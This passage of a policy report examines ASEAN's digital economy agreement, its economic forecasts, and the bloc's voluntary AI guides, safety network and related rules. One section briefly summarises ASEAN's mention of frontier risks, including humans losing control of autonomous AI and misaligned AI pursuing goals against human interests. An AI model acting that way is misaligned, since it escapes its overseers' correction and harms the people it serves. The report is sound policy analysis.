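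Companies could also end up with a new patchwork of rules in place of the old one. An AI company serving the whole region would need to know which countries had agreed to let each kind of data cross borders. The damage depends on which parts of the agreement are optional. If every member must follow the same basic rules and only the projects are optional, the differences between countries will mostly be in services such as payment links. The damage would be greater if the rules on data were optional too, and Gan's example of countries easing data flows in particular sectors suggests that some of them may be.

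### Exceptions and longer deadlines

Governments that have joined every part of the agreement will still be able to use exceptions. Radar Digital quotes Gan as telling CNA that "each country has its own specific concerns", such as privacy, business confidentiality and national security.

A privacy exception could let a government stop a hospital from sending patients' records to a country with weak protection. An exception for business confidentiality could keep companies' secrets out of data that governments or firms share. The national security exception is potentially the broadest, because trade agreements commonly let each government decide when it applies. A ministry could treat a data centre, or an AI model trained on public records, as a security matter.

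During the negotiations, the EU-ASEAN Business Council accepted that governments need exceptions for legitimate public policy but proposed "clear and transparent criteria" for them. Such criteria would let exporters predict when a government might block a data transfer and give other governments a standard to cite in a complaint. No official has said whether the negotiators adopted any.

Poorer members may also have more time to comply. In its official summary, ASEAN promises support for economies at different stages of digital development but gives no timetable. RCEP, the large Asian trade pact, is a precedent. It gave Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam five years before its main rules on data flows and localisation applied to them, and allowed all but Vietnam three more if necessary. A similar schedule in DEFA would delay the rules for the countries that would have to change most. One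 advantage over optional projects is that a grace period ends on a known date, while a country can stay out of a project indefinitely.

### Disputes and monitoring

ASEAN's existing procedure for settling disputes will cover DEFA unless the agreement provides otherwise. Article 1 of the Protocol on Enhanced Dispute Settlement Mechanism (ASEAN, 2019) extends the procedure to "future ASEAN economic agreements" but allows each agreement to set special rules that take priority.

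Only governments can use the dispute procedure, so a company with a grievance has to persuade its own government to act. That government first asks the other for consultations. If the consultations fail, it can ask ASEAN's senior economic officials, the same body that finished negotiating DEFA, to set up a panel. The officials can refuse only by consensus, so the accused government can't block the case alone. Either side can appeal the panel's findings. A government that loses has to change its policy, and if it doesn't, the winner can seek compensation or permission to withdraw trade benefits from the loser.

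This resembles the WTO's system and is fairly strong on paper. But Sim (2020), in *ASEAN Further Enhances Its Dispute Settlement Mechanism*, wrote that members had never used it, which he blamed on bureaucratic inertia and defects in its procedure and structure. He argued that the lack of an effective system undermines investors' confidence in ASEAN's economic agreements. The Centre for International Law likewise records that no member invoked the current protocol's predecessor, adopted in 2004, while it was in force.

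An unused procedure may still be useful, because the threat of a case can push governments to settle quietly. But ASEAN's members have been willing to sue one another elsewhere. The Centre for International Law lists three disputes that they took to the WTO. Singapore complained in 1995 about Malaysia's restrictions on plastics, the Philippines in 2008 about Thailand's treatment of imported cigarettes, and Vietnam in 2015 about Indonesia's duties on steel. The Centre argues that ASEAN's own procedures were available in all three. They can't have been available in the first, which ended more than a year before ASEAN adopted its 1996 protocol, but the Philippines and Vietnam could have used them and chose the WTO instead.

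ASEAN's history partly explains why its members prefer to take disputes to an outside body. According to *If You Build it They Still Will not Come* (2014), the founders wanted to build confidence amid regional security tensions, and economic integration became a focus only in 1977. Governments that value ASEAN mainly for keeping relations friendly have a reason to settle their disputes elsewhere.

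ASEAN members will be able to take fewer disputes over DEFA to the WTO. WTO panels hear complaints under the WTO's own agreements, which contain no general rules on data localisation or source code. Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam can bring some complaints on these subjects against one another under the CPTPP, the trans-Pacific trade pact. If Thailand objected to a Philippine rule on data, ASEAN's unused procedure might be its only formal route.

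The dispute procedure may not cover AI. Article 15 of the Agreement on Electronic Commerce (ASEAN, 2019) applies the procedure to the whole treaty except the article on cooperation, and the available evidence suggests that DEFA treats AI as a matter for cooperation. If the negotiators kept the old exemption, a government's promises on AI would still be part of a binding treaty, but no other member could take it to a panel for neglecting them.

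ASEAN has not publicly named a body to monitor compliance. It did consider the question early, since its summary of the study behind DEFA included a part on governance and responsibilities (ASEAN, 2024). A committee of officials will most likely collect reports from each government and pass them to the economic ministers. Such a committee could notice that a country is late, but it would rely on reports from the governments it is checking. Under the Charter, the Secretary-General monitors whether members obey the outcome of a dispute and reports to the leaders' summit. The leaders then decide by consensus, which must include the leader of the country at fault.

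### The first projects

Gan hopes to have a few projects ready when the agreement takes effect. He named digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents as candidates, none of which is about AI. AsiaOne reported that he also said cooperation on AI and cybersecurity would be important because progress in both requires collective effort, but he named no project for either.

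All three candidates build on existing ASEAN systems, which makes a start in 2027 plausible. Payment links are the most advanced, and Rafitrandi and Setiawan expect them to be among the earliest visible results. Even after the signing, engineers and regulators in each country still have to agree on formats, security and who is liable when a payment or document goes wrong before these systems can connect.

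Kok Ping Soon, chief executive of the Singapore Business Federation, told Cepeda that the key measure of the agreement "will be what businesses experience on the ground". He said companies would look for less paperwork at borders, smoother digital payments and data flows they can trust.

A regional survey in 2026 by ASEAN's business advisory council, CSIS Indonesia and JETRO found similar priorities. Rafitrandi and Setiawan report that nearly 59% of the smaller firms that responded saw DEFA as an important gateway to regional markets. Almost half of all firms prioritized more uniform regulation, better data protection and fraud prevention, and simpler cross-border taxes and customs procedures.

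The same survey found that high costs, uncertain returns and a lack of technical knowledge hold back firms' use of digital tools. Common rules will do little about these problems. A small manufacturer that can't afford the software for electronic trade documents will keep using paper even if every customs office in the region accepts electronic ones. Gan therefore also called for governments to spend on training and work with smaller companies.

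## How much is the agreement expected to add to the region's economy?

No published estimate is based on the agreement that ministers signed. The best-known figure, a digital economy of $2 trillion by 2030, is the best case in a consultancy's 2023 study, which predates the negotiations. The region is not on course to reach it. Economic models of digital trade agreements suggest smaller gains, such as a rise of 13% to 20% in trade among ASEAN's members.

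### The study behind the $2 trillion

Boston Consulting Group, an American consultancy, prepared the study over eight months in 2023 for ASEAN's member states, with support from the Australian government. The study's main purpose was to recommend what DEFA should contain. The economic ministers endorsed it on 19 August 2023. ASEAN's press release from that day, *Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)* (2023), has a headline about ASEAN's plan to "unlock US$2 Tn by 2030".

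The consultants published a short version that October, Boston Consulting Group's *Study on the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2023), and a longer one a year later, Boston Consulting Group's *Study on the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)* (2024). In both, the forecast takes up a single slide. It starts from a digital economy of $300 billion to $400 billion in 2021 and gives three possible sizes for 2030:

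| Scenario for 2030 | Assumption | Digital economy | "Digital penetration" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trajectory | Market growth without DEFA | $1–1.1 trillion | 14–15% |
| Baseline DEFA | An agreement focused on cross-border trade, payments and cybersecurity | $1.4–1.6 trillion | 19–22% |
| North Star DEFA | Further cooperation on data, emerging technology and talent | $1.9–2.0 trillion | 26–28% |

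DEFA accounts for at most about half of the $2 trillion, because the consultants expected the digital economy to triple without it. They also wrote that DEFA could multiply each member's digital economy by four to seven, but that range appears to include the growth they expected without the agreement.

In 2023 the consultants described the DEFA that could produce $2 trillion as "aspirational", and they labelled the 2024 version of the slide "preliminary". These cautions were mostly dropped as others repeated the figure. Feingold and Pfister (2025), in *ASEAN takes major step toward landmark digital economy pact*, a World Economic Forum article, wrote that DEFA aims to bolster a digital economy that could reach $2 trillion by 2030. When the negotiations ended in May 2026, VietnamPlus' *ASEAN aims to become global digital economy hub* still gave the projection as "up to" $2 trillion.

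### How the consultants made the forecast

ASEAN said the forecast came from a "bottom-up model", which usually means that analysts estimate each activity separately and add up the results. Boston Consulting Group lists data providers such as Oxford Economics, Gartner and IDC, but not the model's equations or the rates of technology adoption it assumed for firms. Outsiders therefore can't check how the model converts better payment rules, for example, into a dollar figure. The consultants also surveyed more than 2,000 small firms and reviewed over 30 digital agreements, but they present that work as the basis for their policy recommendations, not for the forecast.

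The forecast defines the digital economy broadly, as a "digital core" of telecommunications, hardware, software, data and AI, plus a "digitally enabled economy", meaning the gains other industries get from going digital through online sales, financial apps or automated operations. It leaves out indirect benefits such as lower carbon emissions and better access to education.

The slide doesn't define "digital penetration", but the percentages are consistent with the digital economy's share of GDP. If so, dividing each scenario's dollar figure by its percentage gives a regional GDP of $7.1 trillion to $7.4 trillion. The digital economy doubles, but total GDP stays about the same. The consultants may have used one GDP forecast throughout, or they may have expected DEFA mainly to move existing business online. A restaurant that starts taking orders through an app enlarges the digital economy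 even if it cooks no more meals. The forecast is therefore weak evidence that DEFA would add $1 trillion to the region's output.

The best case, the North Star scenario, also depends on progress in difficult areas. Its gain of $400 billion to $600 billion over the baseline comes from cooperation on data, emerging technology and talent. The consultants reviewed earlier agreements and found limited success on the movement of workers, which is politically sensitive, and slow progress on data privacy and AI, which governments did not yet fully understand how to govern. They still recommended that DEFA provide for free movement of digital workers, subject to national security, and free flow of non-sensitive data with few exceptions.

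Since the signing, ministers have described an agreement with optional projects and broad exceptions on data, which is closer to the baseline. If it starts in 2027, it would also have less than four years to affect the economy by 2030.

### The smaller estimate

Google, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and the consultancy Bain & Company publish an annual report on the region's digital economy, e-Conomy SEA. In the 2026 edition, released on 21 October, they forecast that its gross merchandise value will reach $368 billion in 2026, up 17% from $315 billion in 2025. They expect $1.1 trillion by 2035, according to *South-east Asia digital economy to hit US$368 billion GMV in 2026* (Cher, 2026). Singapore's trade ministry cited e-Conomy SEA when ministers signed DEFA, as Cepeda noted.

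The Google report and the $2 trillion forecast both cover the ten countries that belonged to ASEAN before Timor-Leste joined, but they measure different things. The Google report uses gross merchandise value, which is the value of goods and services sold on digital platforms (Chee, 2026, *South-east Asia’s digital economy to hit US$368b in 2026*). Online shopping makes up $226 billion of the 2026 total, travel $59 billion, online media $44 billion, and transport and food delivery $40 billion.

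That list omits much of what Boston Consulting Group counted, including telecommunications, computer hardware and the software that companies use internally. Google, Temasek and Bain's *e-Conomy SEA 2025* (2025) also leaves out informal online selling, for lack of reliable data, and financial services, because the units differ. Digital payments should reach $1.65 trillion in 2026, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Solid Growth for Digital Economy in Southeast Asia* (2026). Adding payments to sales would already give just over $2 trillion, but would count many purchases twice.

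In one respect, the Google measure counts more than the other does. When a shopper in Manila buys an imported phone online for $200, the full $200 goes into gross merchandise value, but only the seller's margin, the platform's fee and the delivery charge add to the Philippines' GDP, because the phone was made elsewhere. Neither total therefore shows how much richer digital technology has made the region.

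### Can the region reach $2 trillion by 2030?

The digital economy would have to grow by about 53% a year to get from $368 billion in 2026 to $2 trillion in 2030. It would need to grow by only about 12% a year to reach $1 trillion by 2035. Reuters' *Southeast Asia digital sales set to rise by 17% in 2026* (2026) gives the report's exact forecast for 2035 as $1.14 trillion, which would take growth of about 13% a year. If this year's 17% growth continued, the digital economy would pass $2 trillion around 2037.

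The 53% figure overstates the growth needed, because its start and end values use different definitions of the digital economy. For 2021, Boston Consulting Group put the digital economy at $300 billion to $400 billion, while the 2021 edition of the Google report gave $174 billion for the region's six largest digital markets. Adding the four smaller countries would hardly change the Google total, since they made up only about 2% of sales in 2025. Boston Consulting Group's broader definition therefore gives a total about twice as large. Doubling the 2026 figure as a rough correction gives about $740 billion, and reaching $2 trillion from there would take growth of about 28% a year, still well above the current rate.

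The same correction can split the 2030 gap into two parts. At 13% annual growth, sales on the Google measure would reach about $600 billion in 2030, $1.4 trillion short of the $2 trillion forecast. The sector forecasts in the 2025 edition add up to a similar amount, about $555 billion. On the broader definition, $600 billion becomes about $1.2 trillion. So roughly $600 billion of the gap comes from definitions, and the other $800 billion is growth that the best case included but the region isn't on course to achieve. This split is approximate, because the range that Boston Consulting Group gave for 2021 would allow a definitional share of about $400 billion to $800 billion, and the ratio between the two measures may have changed since then.

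By this calculation, the consultants' forecast for growth without DEFA has held up well, since $1.2 trillion is slightly above the $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion they predicted. Their forecast of extra growth from an ambitious agreement is out of date, because they expected negotiations to finish by the end of 2025. Even their less ambitious baseline depended on DEFA changing how companies trade well before 2030.

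Google, Temasek and Bain have also lowered their expectations. In 2021 they thought online sales could reach as much as $1 trillion by 2030, but they now expect sales to reach that level around 2035.

### AI's share of the gains

Neither study estimates how much AI, or DEFA's provisions on it, will add. Boston Consulting Group attributes the extra $400 billion to $600 billion in its best case to data, talent and "emerging tech" together. Emerging tech includes AI, whose share could be most of that amount or very little.

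The Google report contains more evidence about AI, though none of it concerns DEFA. Florian Hoppe, a partner at Bain, told reporters, including Chee, that online sellers with AI tools see a 10% to 15% improvement in conversion, the share of shoppers who buy. If every seller in the region had gained that much, and every extra sale were new spending, AI would account for about $20 billion to $30 billion of this year's $226 billion in online shopping. The true amount is probably much lower, because many sellers don't use the tools and a shop's extra sales are often taken from other shops.

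People in the region have adopted AI quickly but don't yet use it heavily. About 243 million people in the six largest markets, 58% of the working population, use generative AI, according to Cher. But Reuters reports that Southeast Asia uses 5 million tokens per person, compared with 14 million in Europe and 60 million in the United States. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process, so counting them gives a rough measure of use. Google, Temasek and Bain see the next opportunity in turning wide adoption into deeper use and more economic value, according to Xinhua's *Southeast Asia digital economy to reach 368 bln USD in 2026* (2026).

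The $368 billion excludes some of the largest spending connected with AI. Investors put $21 billion into the region's digital economy in the first half of 2026, and two data centre deals made up $16 billion of it. A data centre in Malaysia that serves AI companies can bring in a lot of money without selling anything to shoppers. DEFA's rules on data flows could influence where companies build such centres, but no one has published an estimate of that effect.

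### Evidence from other digital agreements

Research on earlier agreements supports the claim that DEFA will increase trade, but not that it will double the digital economy. The Asia Foundation's *Digital Trade Agreements in Asia and the Pacific* (2024) suggests that digital agreements promote trade in digitally deliverable services, which companies can supply over the internet, more than traditional trade agreements do. These services include software, accounting and design. Most AI products also belong in this category, so this is the most relevant finding for AI companies.

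Lim, Toh and Xie (2022) used a simulation to estimate the effects of digital economy agreements in their paper *Impact of Digital Economy Agreements on ASEAN Development*. Their computable general equilibrium model is a set of equations describing how industries, households and countries buy from one another. Researchers change one part, such as the cost of trading digitally, and calculate how everything else adjusts. In the simulation, digital economy agreements raised trade between regions by an average of 7.27%, and output in business and financial services by 6.78%. These figures are less certain than their two decimal places suggest, because they depend on how much the researchers assume an agreement lowers costs.

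According to a commentary from CSIS, the Jakarta think tank, the OECD projects that DEFA itself could increase trade among ASEAN members by 13% to 20% and their overall trade by 3% to 4%, depending on how ambitious the agreement is and how well governments carry it out. Nearly all the overall gain would come from trade within the region, which is a little over a fifth of ASEAN's total, so increasing it by 13% to 20% would raise the total by about 3% to 4%.

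ASEAN's trade in goods was worth about $3.8 trillion in 2024, so 3% to 4% of it would be roughly $115 billion to $150 billion a year. That would be a good result for a trade agreement, but it is far below the $1 trillion that people tend to associate with DEFA. The increase in GDP would probably be smaller still, because these figures measure trade, not income.

Few studies have measured what happened after countries signed such agreements. Duval noted in *Sustainability impacts of digital trade policies in the Asia-Pacific* that even formal modelling of digital trade had been limited. ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, called for more and better evidence on how digital commitments affect the economies of ASEAN's members. The effects are hard to measure partly because DEPA dates from 2020, when the pandemic was pushing shoppers online everywhere. The first countries to sign also tended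 to have advanced digital economies already, so the agreements may explain little of their later growth.

In their simulation, Lim and colleagues found that overly restrictive data localisation clauses could reduce the output of the information and communications technology sector, which includes most AI developers. The sector could miss out on much of DEFA's benefit if governments make heavy use of the agreement's exceptions to keep data in their own countries.

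## What else have ASEAN countries agreed on AI?

Apart from DEFA, ASEAN's agreements on AI are not legally binding. Since 2024 its members have approved two guides, a roadmap to 2030 and a declaration founding an AI safety network, and they have included AI in their general digital plans. ASEAN has recommended little on the risks of the most capable AI models beyond further study.

### The 2024 guide

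ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in Singapore on 2 February 2024, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. The guide grew out of the bloc's Digital Masterplan 2025, in which members set themselves the task of writing best-practice guidance on AI.

The Guide (ASEAN, 2024) is voluntary and is mainly for organisations that build AI systems or use them commercially. It covers "traditional" AI, such as a program that screens job applications or estimates whether a borrower will repay. On generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, it contains little more than a list of six risks and a recommendation to write further guidance, although ChatGPT had already been available for over a year.

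The advice rests on seven principles:

- **Transparency and explainability:** people should know when an AI system is involved in a decision and roughly how it reached its result.
- **Fairness and equity:** organisations should test their systems for bias and correct what they find.
- **Security and safety:** they should reduce risks to an acceptable level and protect their systems from attack.
- **Human-centricity:** AI should benefit people and not harm them.
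- **Privacy and data governance:** organisations should protect personal data and keep their data accurate.
- **Accountability and integrity:** humans should remain answerable for what a system does.
- **Robustness and reliability:** a system should cope with errors and unexpected inputs.

Few governments or companies would object to any of these, so the Guide's practical value depends on its detail. For a system that predicts cardiac arrest, ASEAN suggests telling doctors which factors, such as age or blood pressure, most influenced the prediction, so that they can judge for themselves. If a model is too complex to explain this way, a company may instead explain the effects of the model's decisions, or keep records showing that the model gives the same result under the same conditions. This concession is realistic, but a patient who asks why a system ranked her case as less urgent may not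 get a real answer.

The most concrete part is the risk assessment, in which an organisation estimates how likely a system is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be, then rates the risk as low, medium or high (One Asia Lawyers, 2026). The rating helps the organisation decide how closely people should be involved. A human "in the loop" makes each decision with advice from the system. A human "over the loop" supervises the system as it runs and can take over. When the human is "out of the loop", the system makes decisions without human involvement. An online shop could let a program recommend shoes unsupervised, while a hospital would want a doctor to approve every treatment. ASEAN adapted the assessment template from Singapore's data protection regulator, according to the National Law Review.

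Each organisation rates the risk of its own AI systems, and the Guide does not assign anyone to check the ratings. One Asia Lawyers points out that, unlike the EU's AI Act, the Guide neither bans any AI systems nor defines which ones are high-risk. A bank in Jakarta could therefore rate its own credit-scoring program as low risk without contradicting any ASEAN list of high-risk systems. The EU's Act classifies most programs that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

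ASEAN recommends that governments train workers, support start-ups, invest in research, inform citizens about AI and encourage businesses to use tools that put the Guide into practice. These five recommendations do not include passing a law on AI. Existing national laws take priority over the Guide.

### The expansion to generative AI

The ministers published the promised guidance on generative AI at their next meeting, in Bangkok in January 2025. Like the original, it is voluntary for members, according to Juwita (2025) in *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks*.

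The expanded guide (ASEAN, 2025) covers the six risks from 2024: persuasive mistakes, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, copyright infringement, leaks of private information, and bias. It then makes recommendations in nine areas, but only to policymakers at the ASEAN level, and expressly leaves out recommendations to national governments. It also encourages companies in general terms, for example to collect no more personal data than they need and to test their systems for unsafe behaviour.

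A chatbot on a bank's website may depend on one company's model, another's servers and a third's software, so it can be unclear who has to fix a failure. ASEAN suggests that companies agree on their responsibilities in advance, as cloud computing providers and their customers do for security tasks. It also suggests that model developers give their customers standard information about safety, much as food companies label ingredients.

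Another proposal is for ASEAN countries to agree on what counts as an AI incident and how to record one. Without this, a hospital in Thailand and a hospital in Vietnam could log the same failure differently, and neither country's regulator would notice the pattern. ASEAN also wants shared tests that reflect the region's languages and cultures, since a model that behaves well in English may behave differently in Khmer or Tagalog.

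Language affects AI's performance as well as its safety. ASEAN recommends pooling text in regional languages and describes three existing projects that could benefit: Thailand's ThaiLLM; Vietnam's PhoGPT, which VinAI trained on more than 102 billion words of Vietnamese; and Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of models that covers the region's main languages.

But the recommendations appear under the heading "Areas for ASEAN to explore", and most use verbs such as "can" and "could". They have no deadlines, and no official is responsible for carrying them out.

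### The roadmap and the Hanoi documents

The ministers approved the ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030 in the same month, according to *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* (Kao, 2025). The Roadmap is meant to help governments put the principles into practice. The United States Agency for International Development paid for the work, and Access Partnership, a consultancy, did much of the analysis. The US government closed the agency later in 2025, so it can't pay for carrying out the Roadmap.

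The Roadmap's main idea is that countries should do different things depending on how ready they are. In it, ASEAN uses three levels of readiness:

| Level | Examples of recommended actions |
|---|---|
| Advanced | Update existing AI governance frameworks, write provisions to protect at-risk groups, develop technologies that protect privacy |
| Promising | Strengthen the national AI agency, set up a place where companies can test AI under supervision, help businesses of all sizes adopt AI |
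| Emerging | Write a national AI strategy, choose an agency to coordinate it, teach basic digital skills, enforce privacy rules |

This is more useful to a poorer member than the 2024 Guide because it gives the government a place to start. A country with no agency in charge of AI has little use for advice on refining its AI regulations.

After workshops in the region, the consultants also chose eight priorities for ASEAN as a whole, none of which would create a rule for AI developers. Three are about building capacity, namely trained officials, start-ups, and infrastructure such as data centres. Four are about dialogue and cooperation, and one is about secure platforms for sharing data.

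In January 2026 the digital ministers met in Hanoi and issued the Hanoi Digital Declaration and the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2030. Both cover digital policy broadly, including AI, and call for cooperation between governments without placing duties on companies. The Masterplan may matter more than the declaration because officials use these plans to organise their work. The 2024 Guide began as a single item in the previous masterplan, and ASEAN's next instrument on AI could begin the same way.

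### The AI safety network

The ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE) is the only one of these initiatives meant to become a permanent institution. Malaysia proposed it while preparing to chair ASEAN in 2025. The digital ministers endorsed the project in Bangkok that January, and a Malaysian government centre then studied its feasibility and consulted the other members, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). The leaders adopted the founding declaration in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025.

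The network is for all ASEAN members, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network*. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, lists only ten implementing countries in its *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network*, probably because Timor-Leste joined the bloc at the same summit.

CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* gives the fullest summary of the declaration. The network will share knowledge, coordinate research and help governments develop safeguards. It will support the existing Working Group on AI Governance and the senior officials who prepare the digital ministers' meetings. Participation is voluntary, and nothing the network produces will bind members. Civil society organisations, universities and companies are to take part. The labour groups that complained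 about DEFA's secrecy were not offered a similar role in that agreement.

These tasks make the network a forum for cooperation. The summary describes no power to demand information from an AI developer or delay the release of a model. The network could still help governments that have no specialists of their own. For example, if experts in Singapore found that a popular chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in Malay, they could use the network to warn health ministries in Malaysia, Brunei and Indonesia.

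The ASEAN AI safety network has no publicly known budget. CADE reports that the declaration left the funding model and working arrangements to the ministers, with Malaysia drawing up a formal proposal. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, confirmed after the January 2026 ministers' meeting that the secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026).

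The launch has taken longer than Malaysia expected. The Sun Malaysia reported that the office would probably begin operations in early 2026, but in July ASEAN's Secretary-General told a meeting in Shanghai that the network was still to be "formally established within this year" (Kao (2026), in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). By mid-November, no launch, test result or research from the network was publicly known, and its record consisted only of decisions about the network itself. A delay of some months is not unusual for a body that needs money and staff from several governments.

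### The most capable models

Companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI models, and people in Southeast Asia use them. This exposes the region to dangers that its own developers did not create. For example, criminals could use an American or Chinese model to attack a hospital in Manila.

ASEAN addresses these dangers mainly on one page of the 2025 guide, titled "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration". It covers three concerns. A model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. People could lose control of an AI system that acts on its own. A system could be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals in ways that harm human interests. The page also mentions effects on jobs and the environment.

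In January 2025, ASEAN wrote that there was "broad consensus" that current technology could not pose loss-of-control risks. It described misalignment in autonomous systems as a risk for "the longer term". Models have since become much more capable, and many now carry out long tasks with little supervision, so this assessment poorly describes the technology governments face in late 2026.

The recommendations are also modest. ASEAN proposes continued study, meetings where researchers can share work on safety and alignment, and dialogue between the AI safety institutes that some members have. It adds that future security guidelines should consider how advanced AI affects cyberattacks. It does not propose testing models for dangerous abilities before companies release them in the region, or planning how to respond if a model causes a serious emergency.

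AI SAFE could fill part of this gap, since it has a mandate to coordinate safety research. In his Shanghai speech, Kao described a consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans", a far stronger aim than any in the guides. But none of ASEAN's instruments contains a measure that would prevent AI from doing so.

Singapore has taken the subject to global meetings instead. At the United Nations in September 2026, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution to manage AI risks, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). A global approach makes sense for a country that can't regulate the leading developers alone. An ASEAN rule could restrict what those companies sell in Southeast Asia but would have little influence over how they train models elsewhere.

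### Singapore's plans for 2027

For its year as ASEAN chair, Singapore has put more emphasis on using AI than on restricting it. Josephine Teo, its minister for digital development and information, set out its plans in Jakarta on 17 June 2026. Baharudin (2026) reports in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* that she wants to help more small firms, workers and governments use AI. Singapore will invest in shared resources for the region, including language models, training programmes and toolkits for governing AI.

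Its SEA-LION models are an existing example. According to Baharudin, users have downloaded them more than 200,000 times, and companies across the region build applications with them. A small firm in Cambodia that wants a customer-service program in Khmer could start from such a model instead of paying to train its own.

Teo also argued against a narrow idea of "AI sovereignty", in which each country tries to own everything from chips to applications. She thinks most countries should focus on governing AI well and choosing their own technology partners. This argument suits Singapore, which sells digital services to its neighbours and benefits when they keep their markets open. It is also realistic, because few ASEAN members could afford to build advanced chips and models themselves.

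The plans for rules are less specific. *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026) also reports that Singapore wants to deepen arrangements for cross-border data transfers and align the members' approaches to AI governance. Alignment could mean anything from sharing information to writing common requirements. Teo did not propose a treaty, and said ASEAN's strength "has never been about being the same".

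The focus on small firms continues work by the Philippines. In July, Kao said officials were drafting a leaders' declaration on AI and the growth of small firms, with an action plan, for adoption at the November summit. Marcos did not mention the declaration in his reported remarks on the summit's results, so it is unclear whether the leaders adopted it on time. If they did, Singapore will take over a plan to carry out, but otherwise it may have to finish the drafting.

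### The argument over binding rules

Some politicians in the region have wanted more than voluntary guides. In January 2024 Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives, said in Davos that his country would propose a legal framework for AI to ASEAN when it chaired the bloc in 2026. The Philippines' year as chair ended without an AI treaty.

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, argued in Manila in November 2026 that global technology corporations must not dictate how AI develops or how governments control it, according to The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026). Malaysia also called for ASEAN and China to work together on governance frameworks and regulatory safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). Neither position is a proposal for an ASEAN treaty, but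 both rest on the view that companies' goodwill is not enough.

Voluntary guides work least well on the companies that most need them, which is the case for a treaty. A careful bank will assess its AI systems because a scandal would be expensive. A lender that profits from a discriminatory program has a reason to skip the assessment, and the people it harms have no remedy under the Guide. But a national law could also deal with that lender, and a government can pass one without waiting for its neighbours, as Vietnam has done.

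A treaty could create duties between governments, which national laws can't do. For example, if a Thai regulator finds a dangerous fault in medical software that Malaysian hospitals also use, under the guides it may warn Malaysia but doesn't have to. Eleven governments with common requirements would also have more influence over a large foreign developer than any one of them alone.

The US-ASEAN Business Council, which represents American companies with a commercial interest in light regulation, prefers the voluntary approach. It called the 2024 Guide "pragmatic as opposed to fear-based" and linked the Guide's light touch to ASEAN countries' differences in digital readiness, government and institutional capacity. The Roadmap's consultants, who had less to gain, reached a similar conclusion after talking to experts in the region. They reported that top-down approaches "seldom deliver results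 in ASEAN" because the countries differ so much in money, institutions and political priorities.

All 11 ASEAN members signed DEFA, a binding treaty on a difficult subject, so the need for consensus does not by itself rule out a binding treaty on AI. But consensus seems to have weakened DEFA's part on AI, which Kao described in July as cooperation. A separate AI treaty would face the same pressure and could end up binding but requiring almost nothing.

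Unequal capacity is a more serious problem. A rule requiring every government to inspect high-risk AI systems would have little effect in a country with no qualified inspectors. Longer deadlines for poorer members, which RCEP allows, would help only if someone trained inspectors in the meantime.

Supporters of voluntary rules also say that AI changes too quickly for treaties. ASEAN's record supports this up to a point. It corrected the 2024 Guide's thin coverage of generative AI in under a year, whereas its agreement on electronic commerce took about three years to enter into force. But guides also go out of date unless someone revises them. When Kao reviewed ASEAN's work on AI in July 2026, the newest guide he mentioned was from January 2025, and its page on advanced models was outdated.

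No public figures are known on how far governments and companies follow the guides, which weakens both sides' cases. The clearest results are at the regional level, where ASEAN carried out the 2024 Guide's recommendations to create a working group and address generative AI. The two guides contain ten case studies. Four are from Singapore, two are from the multinationals EY and Accenture, and Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam have one each. ASEAN chose these cases as good examples, so they don't show what a typical company does. The selection suggests that practice is most developed where governments and companies already had the most resources.

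The Roadmap's consultants found that efforts to promote responsible AI in the region "tend to falter". Agencies duplicated or contradicted one another's work, some had unclear mandates, and governments favored projects that attracted investors. The consultants acknowledged that many of the efforts might be too recent to have had much effect. A treaty might lead governments to take responsible AI more seriously, but it wouldn't by itself clarify agencies' mandates or provide staff.

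On this evidence, a broad AI treaty would probably achieve little in the next few years, and nobody has shown that the guides change what reluctant companies do. A narrower agreement, in which governments promise to tell one another about serious AI incidents, looks more promising. It would require a contact point in each country and a common definition of such incidents, but not 11 fully staffed regulators. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, has named incident reporting and the evaluation of AI systems as areas where countries with different regulations can find common ground (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). He was speaking about countries in general, but ASEAN's members could build on the 2025 guide, which already recommends that they work out a shared understanding of incidents.

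## Do ASEAN members follow one line on AI?

ASEAN's members do not follow one line on AI. Vietnam has a binding AI law, Singapore relies on voluntary guidance and testing, and most of the others are still deciding what rules they want. They also differ in how freely they let data and specialists cross their borders. Since December 2025 the United States and China have drawn some of them into rival AI coalitions, but differences in law and capacity are so far the bigger obstacle to common rules.

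### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025. It took effect on 1 March 2026 and is the first comprehensive AI law in Southeast Asia. The OECD describes it as inspired by the EU's AI Act but more concerned with national sovereignty, including control over data and infrastructure.

The law sorts AI systems into three classes by the harm they could do. A high-risk system could seriously damage people's lives, health or legal rights, the public interest or national security. A medium-risk system could mislead or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI or AI-made content. Everything else is low-risk. A program that helps a hospital decide whom to treat first would probably be high-risk, a shop's chatbot medium-risk and a spam filter low-risk.

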